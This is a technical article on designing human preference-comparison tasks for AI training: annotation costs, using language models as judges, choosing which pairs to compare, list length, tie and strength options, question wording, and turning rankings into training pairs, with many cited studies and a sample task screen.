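Faster answers save money only if a project pays its workers by the hour. Shah and colleagues paid 20 cents per task in both formats, so comparisons cost them the same even though workers finished them faster. At the median completion times, workers comparing ages earned about $23 an hour, while those counting spelling mistakes earned $1.37. A price per task is therefore a poor guide to what a new project should expect to pay.

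With hourly pay, the cost of a judgment is the wage multiplied by the seconds it takes, divided by 3,600. At an illustrative $20 an hour, comparing two paintings costs 6 cents and rating one costs 15 cents. For captions, a comparison or a rating costs between 5 and 6 cents. Comparing two long answers costs $2.33, or $11.64 if it needs a specialist who charges $100 an hour. Collecting 10,000 such comparisons would cost about $23,300 at the lower wage and $116,400 at the higher one, not counting recruitment, training, platform fees and repeated judgments to check quality.

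The kind of sample can matter more than the choice between comparing and rating. Comparing long answers takes 39 times as long as comparing paintings, whereas switching from ratings to comparisons saved at most about 60% in these studies. Where the task allows it, shortening the texts may save more than switching to comparisons. It also makes sense to collect more information from each reading, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with marked passages.

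### Comparisons made by language models

A language model can make a comparison for far less than these prices. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word fragment. If a prompt containing two long answers and their source document has 5,000 tokens, and the price is $3 per million tokens, one judgement costs 1.5 cents plus a little for the output. Showing the pair again with the positions swapped raises this to 3 cents, still about one-eightieth of the $2.33 for a person. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that their model calls cost a negligible amount compared with annotation, although those calls rewrote answers instead of judging them.

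Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the comparisons are for. Models reproduce average human preferences between systems fairly well. CH-Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of a language model twice, once from 263 comparisons by people on 40 prompts and once from 2,898 comparisons by GPT-4 on 138 prompts. The two rankings differed only in the order of the second- and third-placed versions, which had nearly equal ratings. The sizes of the gaps between versions were less reliable. Training on plain human choices raised the Elo rating by 82 points in the human comparisons but by only 21 in GPT-4's.

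Models can also score individual samples through comparisons. Gao and colleagues had a committee of five models compare video clips on one property at a time, weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on clips that people had rated, and converted the results into scores. The scores' rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the property. The committee beat its best single member on five of six measures, with the largest gains on dominance, the hardest property for the models. But the single models had scored clips one at a time, so the gains could come from comparing clips, from using five models, or from both.

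Predicting what a particular person will prefer is harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared two chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer "neutral". Without any information about the annotator, four models matched that person's answer 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. Random guessing would match 33%. In the recommended setup, one model was given eight of the person's earlier judgements and transcripts of the person explaining them, and it matched 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness. Overall, though, the personalised method did not reliably beat always predicting each person's most frequent answer.

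These percentages are lower than they would be for a choice between two options, because "neutral" was a common answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. Still, the results suggest caution about using a model in place of a particular client or expert. On helpfulness, the models were much less accurate for annotators who chose "neutral" more often (correlation −0.89). On both tasks, they were less accurate for people who often disagreed with other annotators.

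Disagreement between people also limits how often a model can agree with them. CH-Wang and colleagues' four annotators all judged the same 100 items, with a kappa of 0.47. If they chose the two options equally often, two annotators gave the same answer on about 74% of items. A model that matches one annotator 74% of the time on such a task does as well as a second person would.

### Sending only some pairs to people

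A project can reduce its costs by using people where their judgments help most. In Gao and colleagues' committee, for example, people rate a small reference set, and models compare the remaining clips with that set and with each other. A project can also have a model judge every pair in both orders and send people the pairs where its two answers conflict.

Suppose a project needs 10,000 comparisons of long answers, and the model gives contradictory judgments on 15% of the pairs. Having one person judge each of those 1,500 pairs costs about $3,500 at $20 an hour, and the model calls cost $300. The other 8,500 pairs need checking too, because a model can be consistently wrong, for example by always choosing the longer answer. Having two people judge a random 500 of them adds $2,300. The total is about $6,100, compared with $23,300 for having one person judge every pair.

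Two people should judge each of the 500 pairs, because the model's rate of agreement with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. If they agree with each other 85% of the time but with the model only 75%, the model has biases that people do not share. Running the model again on the same pairs will not fix this, because the same biases will affect every answer. In that case, the team should find the kinds of pairs on which the model and the annotators differ, and send more of those to people. If the two rates are about equal, the model's answers are probably good enough to use for the other 8,000 pairs, although 500 checks can miss a mistake that affects only a rare kind of sample.

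## Choosing which samples people compare

Comparisons are easiest to collect for samples that already exist, such as images in a dataset or outputs that a model produced before training. A team can collect them all at once, with as many annotators as it can hire, and reuse the answers for later models. People can instead compare new outputs while the model trains, which takes more work to organise but keeps the comparisons relevant to what the model now produces.

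### Fixed samples or fresh ones

Training changes the model, so a fixed set of comparisons goes out of date. Suppose an image generator first draws deformed hands. People will decide most early comparisons by looking at the hands, and training will correct how the model draws them. If the trained model then oversaturates colours, few of the old comparisons will show how people judge that fault, so the reward model's scores for it will be unreliable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives the theory behind this. The information in the original samples limits a model trained on a fixed set, whereas a model that has learned a little from one batch can generate a more informative next batch.

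Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested several schedules on a nine-billion-parameter language model. In the fixed schedule, every pair came from the starting model. In the periodic schedule, the team drew pairs from the latest model after every 25,600 choices and retrained from scratch each time. In the continuous schedule, the model changed after every 64 choices. The periodic and continuous schedules both did much better than the fixed one. A version of the continuous schedule that also picked informative pairs did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the result that the fixed schedule reached with 200,000.

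A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated these choices in place of people and also scored the results. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they extrapolated that figure from experiments with at most 200,000.

At $2.33 per comparison of long answers, the figure from the previous section, a tenfold saving would cut the bill from about $466,000 to $47,000. But the process is slow, because collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next can start. With 64 annotators on call, each taking seven minutes per comparison, the comparisons alone would take about 36 hours. If each round took a working day, the project would last more than a year. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) also lists repeated model updates and continuous deployment as drawbacks. Continuous training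 can be unstable too. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, earlier methods improved for a while and then collapsed, until the team added a small positive constant to each training signal.

For most projects that rely on people, a few large rounds are probably the best compromise. Some of the new samples should be compared with old ones, so that their scores are on the same scale. The method in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) does this for every pair by comparing a response from the current model with one from the starting model. Fixed samples are still the right choice for ranking an existing collection, or when the dataset already contains the kind of sample that is wanted, as in the work of Yao and colleagues.

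### How different the samples in a list should be

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap between two scores is p(1−p), where p is the chance that the first sample wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 at 90:10 and about 0.01 at 99:1. After m comparisons of a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(m·p(1−p)). Reducing this error to 0.2 takes 100 comparisons for an even match, 278 at 90:10 and about 2,500 at 99:1.

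Taken literally, the formula favours pairs of near-copies, since they are always evenly matched. But people who can't see a difference may stop looking for one. If annotators guess on half of the even matches, the information per answer falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, less than an attentive answer gives on a 90:10 match. Even when people pay attention, comparing near-copies adds little information, because their scores were predictably close.

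A useful pair has two samples of similar quality that differ in a way that matters. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Comparing "positive" with "Neutral." shows which reading of the comment people accept, but "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." differ only in wording, so comparing them shows at most which wording people like.

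A filter can remove near-copies from a list. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models match the preferences of online communities, builds its lists from Reddit comments. It deletes near-duplicates, converts the comments into numerical representations of their meaning, and rejects any candidate whose similarity to a comment already in the list is 0.8 or more. It also selects comments with different levels of popularity and emotional tones. The right threshold depends on the software that measures similarity, so another project would need to set its own by checking some borderline pairs.

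### Varied lists and differing preferences

Samples can pass such a filter and still all express the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that the team selected to differ on one of two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

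Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, nearly always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four responses independently, the list included a traditional one 15% of the time, averaged over the models. In the other 85% of lists, people who wanted a traditional response had none to choose, so their answers could not show that preference.

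To remedy this, the team had one model write all four responses together and told it to represent diverse values. This raised the share of lists with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%.

To see what a model could learn from such lists, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and made GPT-4o the annotator. For each value in turn, it picked the response in each list that best expressed that value. The team trained Llama models on the picks, and GPT-4o then compared their responses with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for DPO, applied after ordinary training on the chosen responses, with a model of 70 billion parameters:

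| Value to learn | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Varied responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The varied lists gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases across two model sizes and four training methods. Using 21 models helped far less than one sentence of instruction because the models were similar.

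The experiment shows that a consistent preference becomes learnable, but GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the outcome, so it doesn't show whether people who hold those values would like the trained model. The instruction also asked for the same kind of variety that the test measured, so a project on humour would have to ask for different kinds of humour.

Zhang and colleagues then used varied lists to collect the Community Alignment dataset. For it, 3,603 annotators in the five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing one response from four. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree about the same list. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses came from the joint instruction and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response. Including the ordinary response is a sensible precaution, since researchers would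 learn little about the model's normal responses from lists of only unusual ones.

### Which pairs to link

With a large pool of samples, people can compare only a small share of the possible pairs. The choice of pairs determines the comparison graph, and a badly connected graph can make the scores far less accurate for the same number of answers. Shah and colleagues show that, apart from constants that depend on the model, the total squared error of the estimated scores is at most about

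σ²d/(nλ2),

where σ measures the noise in the answers, d is the number of samples, n is the number of comparisons and λ2 measures how well the graph is connected.

Suppose each sample is assigned a number, so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. λ2 is the smallest possible value, over all such assignments, of the squared difference between the two samples' numbers, averaged over all comparisons. If λ2 is small, the samples could differ in some large, systematic way that hardly shows in the pairs people compared.

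A weakness of a chain, in which people compare each sample only with its neighbours, is that the scores could climb steadily from one end to the other while every neighbouring pair looked almost equal. Comparing the first of 20 samples with the last means adding up 19 estimated gaps, along with their errors.

For 20 samples, λ2 is 2/19, or 0.105, when people compare all 190 pairs equally often. For the chain, it is 2(1 − cos(π/20))/19, or 0.0013. With 1,900 comparisons, the bound is therefore 0.1σ² for all pairs and 8.1σ² for the chain, so the chain's bound is about 81 times larger.

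The bound reflects the worst pattern of errors, so it exaggerates the typical difference. Shah and colleagues prove that if annotators estimated each gap as a number, the error would depend on the whole graph and not just on its weakest direction, and they conjecture that the same holds for comparisons. By that measure the chain is only seven times worse. The table applies both measures to four ways of comparing 20 samples, with the same total number of answers:

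| Pattern | Different pairs used | Bound, relative to all pairs | Likely error, relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 190 | 1 | 1 |
| Every sample against one reference | 19 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Two groups of ten, joined by one pair | 91 | 57 | 3.9 |
| Chain | 19 | 81 | 7.0 |

The two-group pattern can arise by accident when a project compares old samples only with old ones and new samples only with new ones. Comparing every sample with one reference does well in this calculation, which ignores how predictable each answer is. If the reference is much better or worse than most samples, the answers are easy to predict, so each one provides little information.

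Comparing every pair becomes impractical as the pool grows, since 1,000 samples form 499,500 pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend a low-degree expander, a graph in which each sample has only a few links but no group of samples is nearly cut off from the rest. A random graph usually has this property. One way to build one is to arrange the samples in a random circle, have people compare each with the next, then reshuffle and repeat. Five shuffles of 1,000 samples use 5,000 pairs and give each sample about ten opponents. For the same number of answers, the bound is about 2.5 times that for all pairs, but the likely error is only about 12% higher. With a chain of 1,000 samples, the likely error would be 334 times that for all pairs.

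The circles also ensure that every sample appears. If a project picked 2,000 pairs entirely at random, about 18 of the 1,000 samples would not appear in any pair.

A project can shuffle the samples, split them into lists, and reshuffle for the next round. The new lists then overlap with the old ones, which keeps the comparison graph connected.

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) compares lists with pairs in a simulation with 1,000 texts. Three rounds of lists of ten produced an order that correlated 0.93 with the true one, against 0.92 for 24 rounds of pairs. The amount of data was similar, with 13,500 comparisons implied by the lists and 12,000 supplied by the pairs. The lists took less work because the simulation assumed that ranking ten texts takes as much work as five comparisons, which may be too optimistic for people.

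These calculations apply to pools that people judge on a single question, such as a set of paintings or candidate molecules. In language-model training, each prompt usually has its own small graph, often a single pair. The reward model then has to connect these graphs by learning which features make responses better in general.

### Using earlier answers to pick the next pair

Adaptive selection chooses each pair in light of the answers so far. The simplest version is to run a sorting algorithm with people doing the comparing. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, use Quicksort:

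1. Pick one sample at random as the pivot.
2. Have people compare every other sample with the pivot.
3. Put the losers in one group and the winners in another.
4. Repeat the process within each group until every sample has a place.

If all the answers are consistent, quicksort takes about 71 comparisons on average for 20 samples and about 11,000 for 1,000. If A loses to the pivot and B beats it, we can infer that B ranks above A without asking anyone to compare them.

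The same inference spreads mistakes. If a good sample wrongly loses to the pivot, it stays in the lower group, and the algorithm never compares it with samples in the upper group. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the total shift in ranks is at most twice the sum of the rank distances between the wrongly ordered samples. A mistake between neighbours adds 2 to this limit, while one between ranks 2 and 18 adds 32. Mistakes between samples far apart in rank are rare under the Bradley–Terry model.

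For better accuracy, they sort the samples several times with new random pivots and combine the comparisons. On three datasets, this worked about as well as the best adaptive methods and much better than random pairs, with almost no computation. A model can also supply a rough initial order. *EZ-Sort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2025) uses the image-and-text model CLIP to order the samples before people sort them. If such a system skips a pair because the model seems confident, any mistake the model made on that pair remains.

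Uncertainty-based selection looks for pairs whose answer would teach the reward model most. Asghari and colleagues do it as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A set of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, each predicts the chance that one response beats the other.
3. The program picks the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
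4. The annotator, simulated in this case, chooses a response, and the networks learn from the answer before the next batch.

This rule avoids pairs of near-copies. All the networks predict about 50% for two versions of the same answer, so their predictions hardly vary. A rule based only on how close predictions are to 50% would choose those pairs first.

*PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to editing faces. It keeps a set of guesses about the attributes a user wants, such as age or head position. It then generates two faces so that either answer will rule out about half of the guesses, along the direction in which they are most spread out. In trials of 30 questions with a simulated user, this method found the target attributes faster than random pairs did.

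### When adaptive selection pays

The reported benefits of choosing pairs vary greatly. The method in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on datasets of human preferences. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no improvement in win rates over random pairs when they trained models of up to seven billion parameters on fresh samples. Programs did all the judging in their study, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

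Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh samples from a capable model are already informative enough. Their selection rule may also explain the result. It first picks prompts on which the model's output is unpredictable, which is reasonable, but then picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in score, which are the pairs with the most predictable answers under Bradley–Terry. The result is therefore a warning about that rule more than about choosing pairs on which predictions disagree.

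Adaptive selection also depends on a model that estimates its own uncertainty well. In a simulation in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), one model reached 70% accuracy with 100 selected labels, while a neural network became less accurate after its first 100. Annotators also have to wait while the program chooses questions. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, 2024) reduces this wait by selecting a varied batch of questions at once, so that people can work in parallel without answering nearly the same question twice.

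The more serious risk is that a program will choose certain prompts or opponents too often, which biases the scores. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *UniCBE*, using GPT-4o to judge comparisons between 20 language models. On a scale where the average score was 1, judging a model on a single prompt moved its score by more than 0.25 on average, and judging it against a single opponent moved it by about 0.05. Votes from people on the website Chatbot Arena also contained 81 preference cycles, each among three models.

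Yuan and colleagues' own method favours comparisons with uncertain outcomes but spreads them evenly over prompts and opponents. It reached the same accuracy as random selection with over 17% fewer comparisons. The reduction is modest, but the method also gives some protection against the bias.

Repeated sorting is easy enough to try on any project with a fixed pool. For fresh outputs, random pairs are a reasonable default unless the team can already measure disagreement between predictions. In either case, perhaps a tenth of the pairs should be chosen at random. Adaptive methods often select close calls, which annotators disagree on more than ordinary pairs, so only the random pairs give a fair estimate of the annotators' agreement rate.

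## Choosing the length of the list and the question to ask

A team has to decide how many samples to show on one screen and what to ask about them. A longer list gives more comparisons per screen, but people take longer to judge it and may judge it less carefully.

| Question | What the annotator does | Pairs implied by k samples | Pairs from four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Picks the better of two samples | 1 per screen | 6, on six screens |
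| Best of the list | Picks a favourite | k − 1 | 3 |
| Best and worst | Picks a favourite and a least favourite | 2k − 3 | 5 |
| Full ranking | Puts all the samples in order | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 |
| Scores side by side | Gives each sample a number with the others in view | up to k(k − 1)/2 | up to 6 |

Asking annotators to pick the best and worst of four samples orders every pair except the two middle samples. Asking them to score each sample leaves pairs with equal scores unordered, but the scores also record how good each sample is.

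Counting pairs exaggerates how much a longer list reveals. A choice between two samples gives at most one bit of information. Picking a favourite from four samples implies three pairwise preferences, but it has only four possible answers and so gives at most 2 bits. Picking the best and worst of the four gives at most 3.6 bits, and ranking them all gives at most 4.6. Comparing all six pairs separately could give up to 6 bits, but the extra comes from preference cycles, which a ranking can't record.

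*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) used the best-and-worst question on sets of four historical texts. Two pairs of people agreed more about the worst text (kappas of 0.62 and 0.65) than about the best (0.56 and 0.51). The researchers suspect that this difference was specific to their texts. The same difference could easily appear with generated images, because people may agree more readily on a flaw, such as an extra finger, than on a favourite.

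### How much time a longer list takes

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed crowd workers as they judged how positive single words were. In the selection task, people picked the most positive word from a list and labelled it positive or negative. In the ranking task, they ordered all the words and placed a bar between the negative and positive ones. With k words, selecting took about 4.01 + 0.63k seconds and ranking took about −0.32 + 4.41k seconds, so each extra word added about 0.6 seconds to a selection and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. The times come from 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking, many of whom did both tasks.

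The researchers then counted how many answers a program needed to learn to classify words with 75% accuracy. The program chose which words to ask about, and simulated annotators answered based on existing human ratings of the words.

| Question | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Select from four and label the choice | 468 | 6.53 | 51 minutes |
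| Rank four and label them all | 191 | 17.32 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling but saved only 42% of the time, and selecting was slightly faster still. Because every answer included at least one label, the experiment doesn't show what comparisons achieve alone. The order did help, though, since the 191 rankings contained only 764 labels, compared with the 1,310 needed without any ordering. The 95-minute total for labelling is the least certain, because the 4.37 seconds per label is the average of the two formulas for a list of one word and so is probably an estimate rather than a measurement.

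Selection saves more time over ranking when the words are random. The program then needed roughly 700 selections, which would take 76 minutes, or 315 rankings, which would take 91 minutes.

The best length also depends on the question. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimate that selection gives the most information per second with lists of three words, while ranking keeps improving up to ten words, the longest list they considered. When they assumed different response times, the best option became a choice between two words. A project should therefore time its own annotators on a few lengths before choosing one.

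### Several long samples on one screen

A list can save reading time when samples are longer. An annotator who compares four texts as six separate pairs sees each text three times, but a list shows each text once.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested how many translations to show together. Professional translators saw English material, including news, social media posts and videos, next to one to four Japanese translations. They marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The table gives the time per segment (roughly a paragraph) and the average gap in points between two scores of the same translation, given either by two people or by one person twice.

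| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two people | Gap between one person's two scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at a time, which took 31% less time than showing one and produced the least disagreement between annotators. The case for exactly three is not strong, because almost all of the time saving came from adding the second translation, annotators were most consistent with themselves at four, and social media posts went fastest with two. When asked for the most they could handle, annotators gave answers ranging from two to four.

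Some of the saving may also come from less thorough work. People marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, although the researchers had expected that spotting a mistake in one would help people find mistakes in the others. The time per marked error fell by only 13% when people saw three translations instead of one.

A translation's position on the screen barely affected its score. Appearing beside strong translations lowered its score by about 0.5 points on average. That is small compared with the 17-point gap between annotators, but the two best systems were only 0.6 points apart when three translations were on screen, so a system that always appeared beside strong rivals could drop in the ranking. Choosing the neighbours at random, as this study did, spreads the effect evenly across systems.

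### What projects do in practice

Early projects often used long lists. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time. The image dataset ImageReward also used rankings of four to nine images, as Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues note in *TASTE* (2026).

Several recent image datasets show people only two images at a time, even when they have more for each prompt. *HPSv3* (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in its main dataset. *DyCoRM* (2026) generated five or six images per prompt and made five to seven pairs from them, out of a possible 10 or 15. *CropReward* (2026) has 15 crops of each photograph, and its 106,995 pairs are exactly the number that 1,019 photographs would produce if people judged every pair of crops from the same photograph.

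Zhu and colleagues asked professional designers to compare four designs per prompt in six pairs. One group spent about 16 hours on 400 prompts, or 2.4 minutes per prompt, including the time to learn the task. At their average pay of about $90 an hour, each set of six comparisons cost roughly $3.60. A program then turned each set into a ranking. The released data contain no cycles, which is surprising for 3,600 sets of human judgements. The designers continued only until their ranking was "settled", so the interface may have skipped pairs that earlier answers implied.

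K-Sort Arena, a website that ranks image and video generators, still uses lists. Visitors see four outputs from unnamed models and either pick the best or rank all four, with ties allowed. In *K-Sort Arena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate that picking the best is three times as efficient as judging a pair, because one click implies three comparisons. Their calculation counts clicks and ignores the time people spend looking at two extra outputs.

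In the headline result, a simulation with 50 models, K-Sort Arena found the correct ranking after 716 comparisons, while the Elo system with random pairs needed 11,692, or 16.3 times as many. But K-Sort Arena also used a better statistical model and chose its match-ups more carefully. Showing four models per screen instead of two only about halved the number of comparisons, and showing six helped little more. In the word experiment, ranking four words took 2.04 times as long as ranking two, which would cancel that saving almost exactly. Images may well be quicker to rank than words, as Li and colleagues argue, but they didn't time anyone.

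The recent preference for pairs isn't strong evidence either. *GEMRec* comes close to a useful test because it randomly assigns each user either to sort four images or to play a "battle" mode, in which a new image replaces the losing one. However, its creators have not published a comparison of the two modes.

For images that people can take in at a glance, a reasonable starting point is to show four per screen and ask for the best and the worst. In the word experiment, making two selections from four would take at most 13.1 seconds, compared with 17.3 for a full ranking, and would determine the order within five of the six pairs. For long texts, showing two or three at a time is safer. Pairs are better when people have to inspect fine detail or answer several questions about each sample.

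### Ties

A forced choice makes people pick a winner in every pair, even when they can't tell the two samples apart. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) shows how this affects the results. The researchers compared images made with StruPO, their program for rewriting prompts, with images made by three alternatives. Fifteen people judged pairs for 2,000 prompts, first with a tie option and then without one. They judged beauty and fidelity to the prompt separately, and the researchers used the majority answer for each.

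| StruPO against | Question | Win / tie / loss | Wins plus half of ties | Wins with forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | Beauty | 54 / 22 / 24% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| VisualPrompter | Beauty | 48 / 18 / 34% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | Beauty | 53 / 17 / 30% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Promptist | Fidelity | 36 / 37 / 27% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| VisualPrompter | Fidelity | 39 / 32 / 29% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
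| GPT-4o | Fidelity | 42 / 23 / 35% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

Counting each tie as half a win predicts the forced-choice result to within 0.7 points every time. When people had to choose, the tied pairs apparently split about evenly between the two methods. People may have been guessing, or had slight preferences that cancelled out. The researchers learned almost nothing more about which method was better by forcing a choice. For training, a tie button also marks the pairs where the preference is least reliable.

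*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) also counts a tie as half a win. *TIT-Score* (2025) uses a stricter rule, where an image wins only if at least eight of the 15 annotators express a preference and at least 75% of those with a preference choose it.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret unless researchers explain how they treat ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts award gold, silver and bronze medals to three long research reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairwise comparisons implied by the medals when a tie against a preference counted as disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. The lenient rule must have given more than the half credit the researchers describe, because half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%.

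### Strength buttons

A study can ask annotators how much better one sample is instead of offering them a tie option. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of app screens. The four buttons were "A much better", "A better", "B better" and "B much better", so everyone had to choose one screen from each pair.

Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and weak ones 66.9%, so the strength buttons give some information about reliability. But if 20 people chose at random, each would still match the majority about 59% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. Weak choices were only about eight points above that.

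People also used the buttons differently. Some almost never chose "much better", while one person chose it for about 94% of pairs. Treating everyone's "much better" as equally strong would give that person far too much influence. A project that collects strength of preference should compare each answer with the same person's usual answers, or use strength only to order the pairs within one person's data. If it can't do either, a tie button is simpler.

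### Order and wording

Every screen should show the samples in random order and hide the names of the models. Zouhar and colleagues found that position had almost no effect, but they studied careful professionals giving scores, and shuffling is easy. Shuffling matters more when people sort a list by dragging. GEMRec starts each list in the order of a computed quality score, so when a user leaves the images where they are, it records the computed ranking as a human preference. A random starting order would turn such lazy answers into noise instead of a consistent bias.

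There is less evidence on how to word the question. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that designing these interfaces is more of an art than a science, because researchers have not studied the effects of small changes well.

People can interpret "better" in different ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this with a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. People can judge two short stretches of driving by the points collected or by how close each move was to the best one available. The researchers taught each standard to a different group and changed the question to match. With ten people per group, the answers followed the taught standard significantly more closely than a control group's did. In another experiment, changing only the question also influenced the answers. But programs that learned from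 the group taught to count points performed comparatively poorly, so a clearer standard did not guarantee better training.

The wording of the material people judge can also affect their ratings. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful some prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the average rating by 17.7 points. That figure comes from only two pairs of prompts, and only one of the shifts was statistically significant, but the result is still a good reason to show the same wording of a prompt to everyone who judges its samples.

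Separate questions help when a sample can be good in one way and bad in another. In the StruPO study, on prompts from COCO, a collection of image captions, people preferred StruPO's images to VisualPrompter's for beauty (71% to 15%) but VisualPrompter's for fidelity (36% to 31%). A single question about overall preference would have hidden this conflict. Narrow questions can also produce more agreement. Zhu and colleagues found about twice as much shared preference on typography and spatial accuracy as on colour harmony.

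Extra questions add little time only if people can answer them from what they have already read. When Hwang and colleagues added detailed questions about relevance, coverage and citations, the time for three reports rose to 90 minutes, partly because the experts had to check the cited evidence.

Better instructions seem to be worth the effort. In a smaller test that showed one translation at a time, Zouhar and colleagues replaced their old instructions with a tutorial, clearer guidelines and a scale that described what each range of scores meant. The gap between two people's scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Annotators found 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, but took 11% longer. The researchers made these changes together, so it isn't clear which helped most.

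### A sample task screen

Suppose a team wants an image generator to capture the mood of a description. In the example below, annotators pick the best and worst of four images. They also mark which images are good enough to use, because the order alone doesn't show that.

The tie options follow *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which let annotators choose a tie if two images were similarly good or similarly bad. The minimum times come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings in which people had to spend at least ten seconds on the guidelines and ten on each pair. Its annotators typically took 21 to 28 seconds per pair, so the minimum stops only very hasty answers. The request for a reason comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators explained 44% of their choices. Here, the request appears on only one screen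 in ten to save time.

The instructions appear before the first task and remain available through a link:

> You will see a description and four images made from it. Choose the image whose mood fits the description best, then the one whose mood fits it worst. Judge only the mood, and ignore missing objects and drawing mistakes, such as an extra finger. If the top images fit equally well, select "No clear best". If the bottom images fit equally badly, select "No clear worst". Give your own opinion, and don't guess what other people would choose.

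The task screen shows the images at the same size, in random order and without model names:

> **A fishing harbour at dawn, quiet and a little sad**
>
> | Image A | Image B |
> |---|---|
> | **Image C** | **Image D** |
>
> *Click an image to enlarge it.*
>
> 1. Which image fits the mood best?
> ○ A  ○ B  ○ C  ○ D  ○ No clear best
>
> 2. Which image fits the mood worst?
> ○ A  ○ B  ○ C  ○ D  ○ No clear worst
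>
> 3. Which images capture the mood well enough to use? Tick all that apply.
> □ A  □ B  □ C  □ D  □ None
>
> 4. What decided your choice of the best image? *(on one screen in ten)*
>
> **Next** *(available after 10 seconds)*

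## Turning judgements on lists into training data

After an annotator ranks four images A > B > C > D, a training program can use the answer as one ranking or as six pairwise comparisons. Pairs suit standard methods such as DPO, but they distort the results if the program treats them as independent or keeps the wrong ones.

### Six pairs are not six observations

Some of the pairs follow from others, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The pairs also share the annotator's errors. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe the Plackett–Luce model as a process in which the annotator perceives each sample's latent score with a random error, then sorts the samples by the result. Each image gets only one error per list, so if image A's colours happen to catch the annotator's eye, all three of its comparisons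 in a list of four shift in its favour. If the four images are equally good, A beats C in half of all lists, but in two thirds of the lists where it beats B.

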